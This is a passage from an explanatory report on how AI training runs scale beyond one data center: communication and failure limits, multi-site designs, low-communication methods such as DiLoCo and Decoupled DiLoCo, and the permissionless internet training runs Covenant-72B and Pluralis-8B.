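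Schaipp also replaced the data term in the Chinchilla formula with two terms, one for batch size and one for the number of steps. Larger batches reduce only the first, so processing more text in larger batches cannot remove the error from taking too few steps. Schaipp's constants may be unreliable, because on one of the two datasets the fit implies that a perfect model could predict text without error, which is impossible. The formula for the best batch size is more reliable, since it almost exactly matches an earlier one that other researchers derived from the same runs by a different method. According to that formula, a developer with ten times the data should use batches about 3.7 times as large and take 2.7 times as many steps. Larger runs therefore need more exchanges, and the chips have to complete them faster to keep the run from taking longer.

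### The limits of a single site

Communication eventually limits even a cluster with excellent links. As a developer adds chips to finish a larger run on time, each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Multiplying two square matrices takes arithmetic proportional to the cube of their width, but the data to be moved grows only with the square. As the pieces shrink, the arithmetic therefore falls faster than the data, and eventually the chips spend more time moving numbers than calculating.

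Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this for clusters of Nvidia H100 chips in servers of eight, assuming a three-month training run. They estimated that chips would begin to lose a substantial part of their useful speed at around 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 20 times the rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, so developers would reach it in about two years at recent growth rates.

A developer could accept the waste and keep adding chips until latency imposed a limit that more chips could not raise. Epoch AI illustrates this limit with a model of 120 layers, trained in batches of 4 million tokens. Each training step needs at least 480 exchanges one after another, at 9 microseconds each, so no step can take less than 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run could therefore include at most 1.8 billion steps and about 7 × 10^15 tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter,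 that is enough to train a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed batch size, because the possible training compute grows with the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly as models improve. Using a faster trend reported by other researchers moves the point at which efficiency falls from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, and using DeepSeek's formula moves it to 3 × 10^33. Hardware has also improved since 2024, and Nvidia now connects 72 chips at the speed it once offered within a server of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model already suggested that faster links between servers could support efficient runs of about 10^30 FLOP. Data movement is therefore unlikely to stop a single-site run soon. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through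 2030* projected that electricity would become the limit first.

Recent measurements fit this view. Fan and colleagues trained an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters on 4,096 chips and then on 12,288. With three times the chips, the cluster did 2.95 times as much arithmetic per second, a scaling efficiency of 98.2%. But the batch also tripled, to about 100 million tokens, which is at the upper end of what the batch formulas recommend for a run of DeepSeek-V3's size. The test doesn't show that all the extra text helped the model learn. When the team kept the batch fixed and doubled the chips from 6,144 to 12,288, efficiency was 91.7%. The test was also small by frontier standards. At the speed Nvidia reached, 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take almost two and a half years.

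### Waiting for the slowest chip

In conventional training, which is synchronous, no copy of the model can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one. In another of Nvidia's tests, on only 512 chips, one kind of exchange delayed each step by 0.39 to 0.93 seconds, and nearly all the variation came from waiting for the last chip in each group to start.

One broken chip can stop the whole training run. Developers usually save the model's state regularly so that they can replace the faulty machine and restart every chip from the last saved point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and the chips still did useful training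 more than 90% of the time.

Restarting the whole training run after every failure becomes impractical in larger clusters, which fail more often and take longer to recover. Salpekar and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes about 10 minutes to restart, part of which is spent reconnecting the chips. This leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. At Meta, they restarted only the copy of the model that was using the faulty chip, while the other copies continued training. The returning copy fetches the current parameters from its neighbors and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This cuts the interruption to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. They measured the recovery time on 98,000 GPUs but tested the effect on model quality with only 256, where they found no significant decline.

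Meta could do this because it owns every machine and can keep spares ready. In a volunteer network, a participant may switch off a computer at any time and never return. Avraham and colleagues point out that under conventional synchronous training, one such departure would stop everyone else.

Companies build dense clusters because conventional training exchanges so much data that only very fast links can keep the chips busy. Chips on two continents would calculate the same gradients as chips in one room, but would take longer, and Meta's cluster already has copies of one model in different buildings. The 5,000-year figure falls in proportion to the amount of data exchanged, so a method that sent a ten-thousandth as much would reduce it to about six months. Researchers are trying to reduce this communication, both between a company's own distant data centers and over home connections, which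 would weaken the need for a single site.

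## Can one company train a model across distant data centers?

Companies have a strong reason to train models across distant data centers, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects the largest training clusters to need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. That is more than the Grand Coulee Dam, the biggest power plant in the US, can generate. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, has said that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five would "take some work."

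A utility that agrees to supply such a site has to invest in the grid for a single customer and may never recover the money if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to clear the queue. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the US carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own electricity, as xAI did for the first stage of its Colossus data center in Memphis, but Epoch knew of no planned AI site that would generate more than one gigawatt this way.

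Smaller amounts of power are easier to find. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so for most of the year they have capacity to spare. Epoch cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. But this capacity is scattered across the country, so to use it for one training run, a company has to make distant data centers work together. It can link them with very fast cables or change the training method so that they exchange less data.

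### Buying faster links

Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt training run to test whether one company could train a model across distant data centers. It picked 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern US, spread from Illinois to Philadelphia to Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of unused capacity. The largest, at Rock Springs in Maryland, generates 2% of the electricity it could in a year. In the design, the company builds a data center near each plant and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable.

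Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-chip servers, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, the GPUs would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 50 times the speculative estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch assumed that the company would use this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for any one token.

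The sites use data parallelism, so each processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. How quickly they must combine their gradients depends on the batch size. Epoch used batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size it extrapolated from research suggesting that the largest useful batch grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. The run then needs about 1.8 million updates, and each step can last about 5 seconds. Epoch limited synchronization to 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, synchronization would add only five days to the run.

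Distance uses up little of the 250 milliseconds. Light travels through fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. The switches at the 23 sites add less than one millisecond in total.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. A gradient for 72 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The sites split their gradients into pieces and pass them around the ring in both directions, each adding its own contribution until the sums are complete, and then send the sums back. Each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction. This takes around 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, or about 220 milliseconds including the delay from distance.

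A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch found it surprisingly affordable:

| Part of the network | Epoch's assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying and supplying the fiber | About $60,000 per km for 4,800 km | $290 million |
| Optical switches | About 240 at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| Total | | $410 million |

The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than half a percent to construction costs. Most of the fiber's cost is digging the trench, so extra capacity is cheap after that.

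The result depends heavily on the batch size, and nobody has tested batch sizes at this scale. Schaipp's formula for the best batch size, extended to a run of 2,000 trillion tokens, gives about 300 million tokens. The run would then need about 3.6 times as many updates, and each step would last 1.3 seconds, so a 220-millisecond exchange would take a sixth of the step. The company could avoid much of this delay by sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still calculating the rest, an overlap that Epoch's worst case leaves out. It could also reduce the delay by buying more fiber.

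### Why companies would still prefer one campus

Epoch's network is hypothetical, and Epoch doubts that these particular power plants would have available capacity. Epoch also assumes that engineers have already solved the problems of coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips within a site.

Even if the network worked as designed, Epoch expects companies to choose a single campus when they can get one. Long links add more ways for a training run to fail, and they complicate scheduling and saving the model's state. The company would also need permits for many building sites and for cables that cross state lines, and skilled workers in each place. A single campus can use any training method that works across distant sites, and future methods might need too much communication to work across them.

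Companies were already planning very large campuses when Epoch wrote. The developer Crusoe said it had designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming so that it could grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch predicted that companies would build sites of several gigawatts before spreading a training run across many sites, and would prefer many sites only above about 10 gigawatts in total. Each site might still use from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts at that size. Spreading a run across many sites is therefore mostly a fallback, but it means that a shortage of giant sites probably won't stop training runs from growing.

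### Exchanging results less often

The other approach changes the training method. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed one at Google DeepMind whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. The company divides its chips into groups called learners, each of which could be a whole data center. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Every learner starts with the same parameters, θ.
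2. Each learner trains its own copy on different text for H steps, without communicating with the others. These are ordinary training steps, with chips inside the learner exchanging results as usual.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from θ. The learners share these differences and average them.
4. A second optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All the learners continue from the result.

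With M learners, the average in step 3 is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

θ_m is the set of parameters that learner m reached on its own. If the second optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the learners' models. Douillard and colleagues found that adding momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one, gave much better models.

Because the learners exchange results once every H steps, total communication falls by a factor of H. With eight learners and a standard collection of web text, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of conventional training with 500 times less communication. In Epoch's 23-site design, exchanging once every 500 steps would reduce the average traffic on each link from about 240 terabits per second to about half a terabit per second, a tiny fraction of a transatlantic cable's capacity. But nobody has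 shown that DiLoCo matches conventional training with 23 learners and 72 trillion parameters.

Quality can suffer because the learners train on different text. After many separate steps, their parameters have changed in somewhat different directions, and averaging cancels part of what each one learned. If two learners make changes of the same size at right angles to each other, the average change is only 71% as long as either one. With eight such changes, all at right angles, it is 35%. Real learners' changes are more alike than this, but combining them still gets harder as learners are added.

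DiLoCo cuts the total amount of data sent between data centers but sends it in bursts, so the links still need high capacity for short periods. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. However, all the learners still train in step, so if one data center slows down or fails, the others have to wait.

### Letting each site keep its own pace

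Google DeepMind removed this restriction in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). A central program called the synchronizer keeps the shared copy of the model on ordinary processors, and the learners never wait for it or for one another.

In its experiments, the team split the parameters into 24 fragments. At each step, the synchronizer collects one fragment from whichever learners are ready, combines their versions and sends back the result. It therefore updates each fragment every 24 steps, much more often than once every few hundred. It can proceed with one learner, but if time allows, it waits up to about one training step for others. A learner that has been offline for a long time can rejoin by copying the current state from another learner.

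The synchronizer gives more influence to learners that have done more useful work since their last update. Each learner's weight is:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The first term measures how much text the learner has processed. The second is the average size of its batches, which matters because gradients from larger batches are less noisy. If a learner loses half its chips but takes the same number of steps, it processes half the tokens in batches half as large, so it counts for a quarter as much. To limit cancellation, the team also averages the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately. They found this improved results as they added learners.

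The model scored worse when the synchronizer didn't wait for slower learners. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners that used two generations of Google's chips and ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, and the model averaged 54.4% on text tests and 37.6% on tests with images. When it accepted whichever learner arrived first, the chips worked all the time, but the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. Adding a short wait raised the scores to 55.3% and 37.0% and still kept every learner busy. A company could therefore combine older and newer chips in one run, although this test used a very small model.

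### How much Decoupled DiLoCo gains

Douillard reports that in simulations, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second between eight data centers, compared with 198 for conventional training. Under heavy simulated hardware failures, it spent 88% of the time on useful training, compared with 27% for conventional training. In actual training runs, its models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

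The 27% figure makes the gain look larger than it would be against the best conventional system. It describes training without any way to carry on with fewer chips after a failure. Google already has a system that can do this, often called elastic training, and the simulation gives it 58%. The table shows the share of the cluster's time that goes to useful training as the simulated cluster grows:

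| Simulated chips | Conventional | Conventional, elastic | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulation also assumes rather unreliable chips. Each one fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or about one per GPU every 3.4 years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 4 million chips to fail as often as the one in the headline comparison. The advantage over elastic training is therefore probably no more than about 10 percentage points at the sizes companies use in 2026. The advantage would matter much more for clusters of a million chips or more.

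The team ran its experiments on thousands of chips at most. To imitate larger clusters, it generated lists of random failures and shrank the training batches as if the chips had gone offline. This tests whether failures damage the model, but not whether the networking and software would work with a million chips.

The evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo matches the quality of conventional training is good for small models. The 0.3-point difference in benchmark scores is smaller than the variation among the conventional runs, whose average on image tests ranged from 58.5% to 59.4% as the simulated failure rate changed. Decoupled DiLoCo also matched conventional training for ordinary models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models were a harder test, because tokens must be spread evenly across the experts and each learner can balance only its own tokens. Two of these models, with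 2.8 billion and 3.8 billion active parameters, also performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

But all these models are tiny by frontier standards. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The team argues that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with the original DiLoCo. That makes success at a larger scale more likely, but it still needs to be tested.

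In the most realistic test, DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is fairly easy to get from existing internet connections between data centers. Relative to model size, that is 200 to 500 times less capacity than Epoch's private ring. Training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, but that comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because nobody would choose to run conventional training over such slow links.

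The team also tried to use chips that become available only some of the time, such as those customers leave idle at night. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners throughout, adding up to 12 more for half of the work. With all 12, the run took 62% as long as with the original four alone, while conventional training took 80% as long. With smaller additions, conventional training became slower, because it lost more time reorganizing the work and sending gradients than it gained from the extra chips. The 62% is almost exactly the best possible result if adding learners takes no time (half the work at normal speed and half at four times the speed takes 62.5% of the time), so the calculation probably includes little of the time they take to join.

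### What companies do in practice

Companies have been training models across several buildings for some time. Google trained its earlier Gemini models on groups of 4,096 chips "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites," according to Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian, quoted in *multicluster training*. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI estimates that Google used between 2 and 20 groups of 8,960 chips, probably in two to four nearby buildings and possibly all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. The buildings were probably close enough for conventional data parallelism, so Gemini 2.5 is weak evidence about training across regions.

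NVIDIA tested a much longer distance, about 1,000 km. It trained the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, then split the work between two data centers that far apart. The split run was over 96% as fast as the single-site run, largely because the chips kept calculating while data moved between the sites. So 1,000 km is no great obstacle for a model of that size. However, a cluster with 30 times as many chips would finish each batch sooner, and the links would have to be much faster to keep up. NVIDIA sells the chips and much of the networking for this kind of system.

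Engineers call the connections between data centers "scale-across" networks, a term that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used in 2025. "Scale-up" links join chips within a server or rack, and "scale-out" links join the racks in a data center. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google's Virgo network will let the company treat a whole campus as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect sites in different regions. It gives power, cooling and space as the reasons for building these networks.

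Some of these networks are already running. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart for WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure provider. The link carries 111 terabits per second, about 2% of what Epoch's design requires between neighboring sites. DriveNets calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind, but its validation test compared racks within one site with just one rack at each of two sites, so it is weak evidence of how a full training run would perform.

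Microsoft is linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as part of a wider network meant to support training across several of its cloud regions. According to Epoch, the Wisconsin site alone will eventually use several gigawatts. Microsoft is therefore both building very large campuses and connecting them.

A much smaller company, Core Automation, has reportedly trained across the greatest distance, connecting clusters 9,000 miles apart in a November 2026 run. The lab, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to let small teams with AI agents do work that used to take whole organizations, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. A signal takes about 145 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles of fiber and back, which is tolerable if the sites exchange results every few minutes but could slow training if they do so several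 times a second. The difficulty of the run therefore depends more on the size of the model and the frequency of the exchanges than on the distance.

In all these cases, one organization owns or rents the chips and decides what they do. Multi-site training lets a company that can't get 10 gigawatts in one place use that much power across several sites to train one model. But the company still has to pay for all the chips. In Epoch's design, the 23 data centers and their servers cost as much as they would on a single campus, and the cable adds to that cost.

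The methods also take advantage of central control. In Epoch's design, one company has to secure the cable route and commit every site to the same job for 100 days. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner reports how many tokens it has processed, and the synchronizer uses that number to weight its parameters. This works well when Google runs every learner, but a stranger running one could exaggerate its work to gain influence over the model, or send back parameters that make the model worse. Projects that have adapted DiLoCo for independent owners, using variants such as SparseLoCo that compress the exchanges further, have to handle both this risk and slower connections.

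## Can independent owners train a model together over the internet?

A project that pools strangers' machines has to cope with slow connections, the risk of false or harmful contributions, and unequal hardware. One contributor may offer a server with eight data-center chips and another a gaming PC. Owners can also leave at any moment.

Cheating is a particular worry when a project pays its contributors, because someone could copy another participant's work, or send plausible-looking numbers without training anything, and collect the same reward. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that when the startup Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter training run to anyone in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately.

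Earlier projects avoided the problem by admitting only approved contributors. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, using at most 112 H100 chips. The Psyche project's Consilience had 40 billion parameters and trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Both runs showed that training over the internet could work, but the models were weak. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing earns 25%.

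Two training runs that ended in 2026 were permissionless, meaning that contributors could join without individual approval in advance. In Covenant-72B, every participant held a full copy of the model and therefore needed a powerful server. In Pluralis-8B, each participant held a part small enough for a gaming graphics card, but this required participants to exchange data for every piece of text.

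### How Covenant-72B cut the traffic

Covenant AI, a startup, began its run in September 2025 and published the result in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how up to 20 peers at a time trained it, where a peer is one participant's server. Their method, SparseLoCo, builds on DiLoCo and greatly shrinks what the participants send. Each round has four steps:

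1. Every peer r starts from the shared parameters θ and trains on its own text for 30 steps, ending at θ_r. Its change is Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
2. The peer adds e_r, its leftovers from earlier rounds, then keeps only the largest values and rounds them to 2 bits: S_r = Q(Top(0.95 × e_r + Δ_r)).
3. It saves whatever it did not send: new e_r = 0.95 × e_r + Δ_r − S_r.
4. Every peer downloads the others' S_r and makes the same update: new θ = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ S_r.

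Here R is the number of peers whose changes count in that round, and Q is the rounding. The step size α was 1 for most of the run. The team lowered it to 0.65 when the loss stopped improving late in training.

Saving the leftovers, called error feedback, keeps small but persistent changes from disappearing. Suppose a parameter needs to move by 1 unit every round, but the peer only sends changes above 5 units. Each round, the peer multiplies the saved amount by 0.95 and adds the new change. The total grows from 1 to 1.95 to 2.85 and passes 5 in the sixth round, when the peer sends it. The factor of 0.95 makes old leftovers fade, because they come from an older version of the model.

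SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The peers also exchange results only once every 30 steps, so they send about 4,400 times less data than if they shared full gradients at every step.

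At this compression, each peer uploads about 2 gigabytes per round and downloads the changes of up to 19 others, which come to about 38 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time calculating. For INTELLECT-1, a model with about a seventh of the parameters, the figure was 82%.

The stated download limit was 500 megabits per second for each node, but at that speed 38 gigabytes would take ten minutes. The limit probably applied to each of a peer's eight chips, which would give the peer 4 gigabits per second and a download time of about 75 seconds. Few homes have a connection that fast. The downloads also grow with the number of peers, so a run with 200 peers would need roughly ten times the bandwidth or much longer pauses.

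### Checking and paying strangers

Covenant ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people in its own token for AI-related work. Peers uploaded their model changes to online storage rented from Cloudflare. Under a selection system called Gauntlet, a program called the validator chose which changes everyone should download.

The validator mainly tests a peer by applying its change to the model and measuring whether the model then predicts a small sample of text better. Testing every peer on a lot of text would be slow, so the validator tests only some peers each round and keeps a running ranking, similar to chess ratings. It also runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether it started from the current version of the model.

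Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the text, which helps catch copying. A peer that trained on its portion should improve the model's predictions there more than on other text. If the improvement is larger on other text, the peer gets a negative score. Before averaging, peers rescale every change relative to the median size, so nobody can take over the model by sending enormous numbers.

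At least 70 peers contributed during the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and the validator accepted work from 16.9, although it had room for 20. The surplus peers made it easy to replace anyone who left. But the 94.5% figure accounts only for the time peers spent communicating, not for the work the validator rejected. If the rejected peers did as much computation as the accepted ones, only about two-thirds of the computing power went into the model. Some rejected peers may have cheated by doing very little computation, so the real loss could be smaller.

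Participation also fell short of the plan. The team had to extend its training schedule to reach enough tokens, and the final total of 1.1 trillion was still slightly below the 1.2 trillion minimum announced in *Checkpoint One*, Templar's own progress report.

Anyone could join without permission, but few people could afford to. A peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. At 21 minutes per round, the 6,190 rounds took at least three months, so a peer that stayed throughout would have paid around $110,000. Cruz works on a rival system and has a reason to stress the cost, but the hardware requirement comes from Covenant's own paper. Covenant-72B is good evidence that strangers with data-center servers can train a model together, but it provides little evidence about people with ordinary computers.

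### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023) and LLM360's K2 (2024). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. The compute figures are estimates from the rule C ≈ 6ND.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
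| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
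| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Across the seven tests, Covenant-72B averages 69.6%, K2 69.3% and Llama 2 70B 71.3%. Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute and came within two points of Llama 2 70B, which used 75% more compute.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison did not control for differences in data, tokenizers, training recipes and token budgets. Developers learned a lot about choosing training text after Meta made Llama 2, and better text could mask some damage from the compressed exchanges. The choice of text clearly affected the MMLU score, which was 62.5% after the main phase, which used only web text, and rose to 67.1% after a short final phase on a mixture richer in instructions, code and math. Without that final phase, Covenant-72B would have been behind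 both older models on MMLU. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same text in one data center. The team did this only at small scale, where SparseLoCo did better than conventional training on the tests where the large model excelled.

After pretraining, the team adjusted the model on example conversations, separately from the pooled run. The chat version was the best of the group at following detailed instructions (64.7%, against 45.5% for K2's chat version) and on a set of competition math problems. It was worse than K2 on grade-school math word problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

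The evidence suggests that permissionless training over the internet gave about the quality one would expect for the compute, but it doesn't show that pooled training has reached the frontier. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026." Covenant-72B was trained with about a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and slightly less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022.

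### How Pluralis-8B split the model

A full copy of Covenant-72B takes about 290 gigabytes of memory at 32 bits per parameter, and training needs more. To use smaller machines, a project has to divide the model among them. Pluralis did this with a system called Agora, training an 8.6-billion-parameter model between May 14 and June 23, 2026.

Agora uses pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's 32 layers into seven stages, with six layers in the first and last and four in each of the others. Each contributor's GPU holds one stage, and several GPUs hold copies of the same stage. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, choose one machine per stage and pass the text through them in order, then go back through the same machines to calculate the gradients. They send more work to faster machines and skip any that have stopped answering. A contributor who leaves therefore takes away only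 one copy of one stage.

Without compression, sending data between stages would be too slow for training over the internet to be practical. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each stage passes on 5,120 numbers per token, or about 671 megabits in total. Sending that takes more than 3 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while a typical contributor needed only about 0.28 seconds for the calculation. Agora cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, to about 51 numbers per token.

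Agora can do this without losing information because of how these models work. Each layer adds its output to a running total for every token. Avraham and colleagues designed the layers so that everything they add is a mixture of the same 51 fixed patterns. If U is the table of patterns, a sender needs to transmit only the amounts of each pattern:

c = (x − p − t) × U

Here x is the full list of 5,120 numbers, and p and t are parts that depend only on the token and its position, which the receiver already has. The receiver recovers the list exactly with x = c × Uᵀ + p + t, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. This method gives the model less freedom, with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters instead of the roughly 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape.

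Copies of the same stage also have to stay similar. Each machine updates its own copy instead of exchanging gradients at every step, and every 20 steps the copies average a different 5% of their parameters, so a full cycle takes 400 steps. Training continues while the averaging runs in the background. To keep the updates made in the meantime, each machine adds to its current parameters only the difference between the average and the values it had when the averaging began.

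A newcomer starts with an outdated copy of the model. For 400 steps it only receives averages, and for another 100 it does real calculations that don't influence the others. At about 50 seconds per step, it waits around seven hours before its work counts. With this warm-up, Avraham and colleagues saw no jumps in the loss when newcomers began to contribute.

Tests of other weaknesses used a smaller model with about 1 billion parameters. Training still worked when the fastest machines did ten times as much work as the slowest. But it slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed an averaging round, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. Agora therefore makes a machine quit if it fails two out of three rounds.

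### Who trained Pluralis-8B

The run processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days, and 330 contributor machines took part. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, including returning machines, but Agora still kept a steady speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, apart from two brief drops.

By the paper's numbers, Pluralis had roughly 100 GPUs working at any moment, though Brukhman writes in Fair Observer that it trained across "thousands." Contributors supplied 330 machines over the whole run, each with one GPU, but Pluralis admitted only 60 contributors at a time and added about 44 machines of its own. It kept those machines in a corporate data center, and Covenant's peers needed data-center chips, although Brukhman writes that both runs took place entirely outside corporate data centers.

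Agora attracted far more volunteers than it could use. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses, and Agora admitted 208, usually after a wait of several hours. Most rejections (89%) happened because Agora was full. Adding copies of a stage makes it harder to keep the copies similar, so Pluralis chose not to add machines even to the last and slowest stage. It expected the harm to learning to outweigh the extra speed.

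The contributors also had better hardware than the term "consumer GPU" suggests. Each needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Of the machines, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had professional or data-center cards. Half the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a gaming PC has. Many of the gaming cards were probably in rented servers.

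Pluralis still ran much of the system:

- It hosted the first and last stages entirely and four machines in each of the five middle stages.
- Its machines did all the averaging, because an unreliable contributor could have spoiled a round for everyone.
- Its Authorizer program checked each newcomer's hardware and software, assigned a stage, and issued the credentials that let machines recognize one another.
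- It stored the saved copies of the model and monitored the run.

The first and last stages alone had 30% of the computing power. If Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were as fast as the average machine there, the company supplied about 48% of the total. Avraham and colleagues say that this run "was not decentralized" and that their goal is a system without a central operator.

They also present Agora as a system in which no single party ever holds the full model, but this was true only of the contributors, whom Pluralis allowed only into the middle stages. Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and kept the saved copies, so it could have put the whole model together.

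Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its chips could theoretically perform. That is 63% of the figure for a cluster of H100 chips training a model of similar size, a good result for scattered machines. Machines with longer delays worked more slowly, but they also tended to have weaker chips. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will be easier to train this way. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation, so each machine needs half as much bandwidth for the same amount of computation. The argument is sound for traffic, but a very large model also needs more stages, each of which adds another trip across the internet, and the limit on the number of copies remains. Nobody has tested the net effect in a model of frontier size.

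There is less evidence of Pluralis-8B's quality than of Covenant-72B's. It was trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. Its final training loss was 2.41, slightly above the trend of a reference run in a normal cluster, which the team continued for less than half as long. The reference run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not how much the compression itself reduces quality. The paper also reports no benchmark scores to compare with those of an ordinary model of this size. Pluralis-8B is therefore better evidence that the engineering works than that the model is good.

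### Paying contributors and owning the model

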